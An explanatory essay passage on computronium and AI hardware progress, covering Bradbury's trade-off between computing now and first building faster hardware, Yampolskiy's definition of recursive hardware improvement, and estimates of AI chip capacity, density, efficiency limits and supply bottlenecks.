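Computronium can't help a system until somebody has designed and manufactured it, and the design work has to run on ordinary chips. A system that already used nearly all its compute for self-reflection would have little left for inventing a new material.

Designing computronium is also harder than packing atoms together. Futurismic (2011) quotes Suzanne Gildert's objection that matter in a sense already computes, because every atom continually computes its own behaviour. The difficulty is making it compute something people care about.

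Bradbury describes the choice as a trade-off between starting a calculation on the hardware at hand and first designing and building something better. If a job would take T years on present hardware, and it takes B years to build hardware that is g times as fast, waiting pays off only if

B + T/g < T.

If the new hardware takes three years to build (B = 3) and runs 100 times faster than ordinary chips (g = 100), a job that would take ordinary chips ten years would finish after 3.1 years, so it is worth waiting. Ordinary chips would finish a two-year job before the new hardware was built, so waiting wouldn't save time however large g was.

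Bradbury also expected computronium to be specialised for particular problems, and to need rebuilding when its owner wanted to think about something else. A self-improving system changes the way it thinks, so the best hardware for one version might be a poor fit for the next. General-purpose hardware would avoid the rebuilding but would be slower.

Progress is still possible despite this circularity, since each generation of chips can help engineers design a slightly better one. Yampolskiy counts a hardware gain as recursive improvement if the system engineers the better hardware itself, but not if it just buys more of the hardware it already has. This distinction also matters when interpreting figures on hardware growth.

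In October 2026 Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimated that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling about every nine months. In 2023 it had grown roughly sixfold. These figures measure total capacity. Selling ten times as many identical chips adds ten times as much capacity, but the chips also need ten times the space and electricity, so they are no closer to computronium.

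Density, the computing done by each chip or each kilogram, grows more slowly. Heffernan summarises several measurements in *The 2030 Compute Landscape*. Among them, *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the performance of the leading machines had also grown about 2.5-fold a year, from 1.6 times as many chips and 1.6 times the performance per chip. Over a longer period, the peak performance of AI chips has risen about 36% a year, and the energy efficiency of the leading machines has improved about 34% a year.

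Progress can be faster on particular kinds of work. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) reports Epoch AI's estimate that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, while peak capacity for 8-bit operations grew 2.6-fold. By this measure, one GB300, a recent Nvidia chip, does the work of eight previous-generation H200s. The gain came partly from better memory and faster links between chips. Epoch AI expects the next generation to improve performance only about 2.2-fold. When it tested the GB300 on Kimi K3, the chip achieved about half the predicted speed.

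If energy efficiency keeps improving at 34% a year, it will reach Ho and colleagues' limit for silicon in the early 2040s, though their estimate could be off by a factor of ten or more. Further gains would need a different kind of device, such as reversible logic. If performance per chip grows at 36% a year, it will take about 165 years to rise 10^22-fold. Lloyd similarly calculated that Moore's law would take 250 years to close the gap of 40 orders of magnitude to the ultimate laptop, but he thought it highly unlikely that the trend would continue that long (quoted in John Clark, 2000).

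AI could speed up chip design, but the chips would still have to be made. Hindustan Times' *The AI rush is hitting a bottleneck* reported in spring 2026 that hardware makers had invested too little to keep up with demand, leaving too few chips to fill the data centres under construction. The price of renting an H100, a four-year-old design, had risen by about 30% since the previous November.
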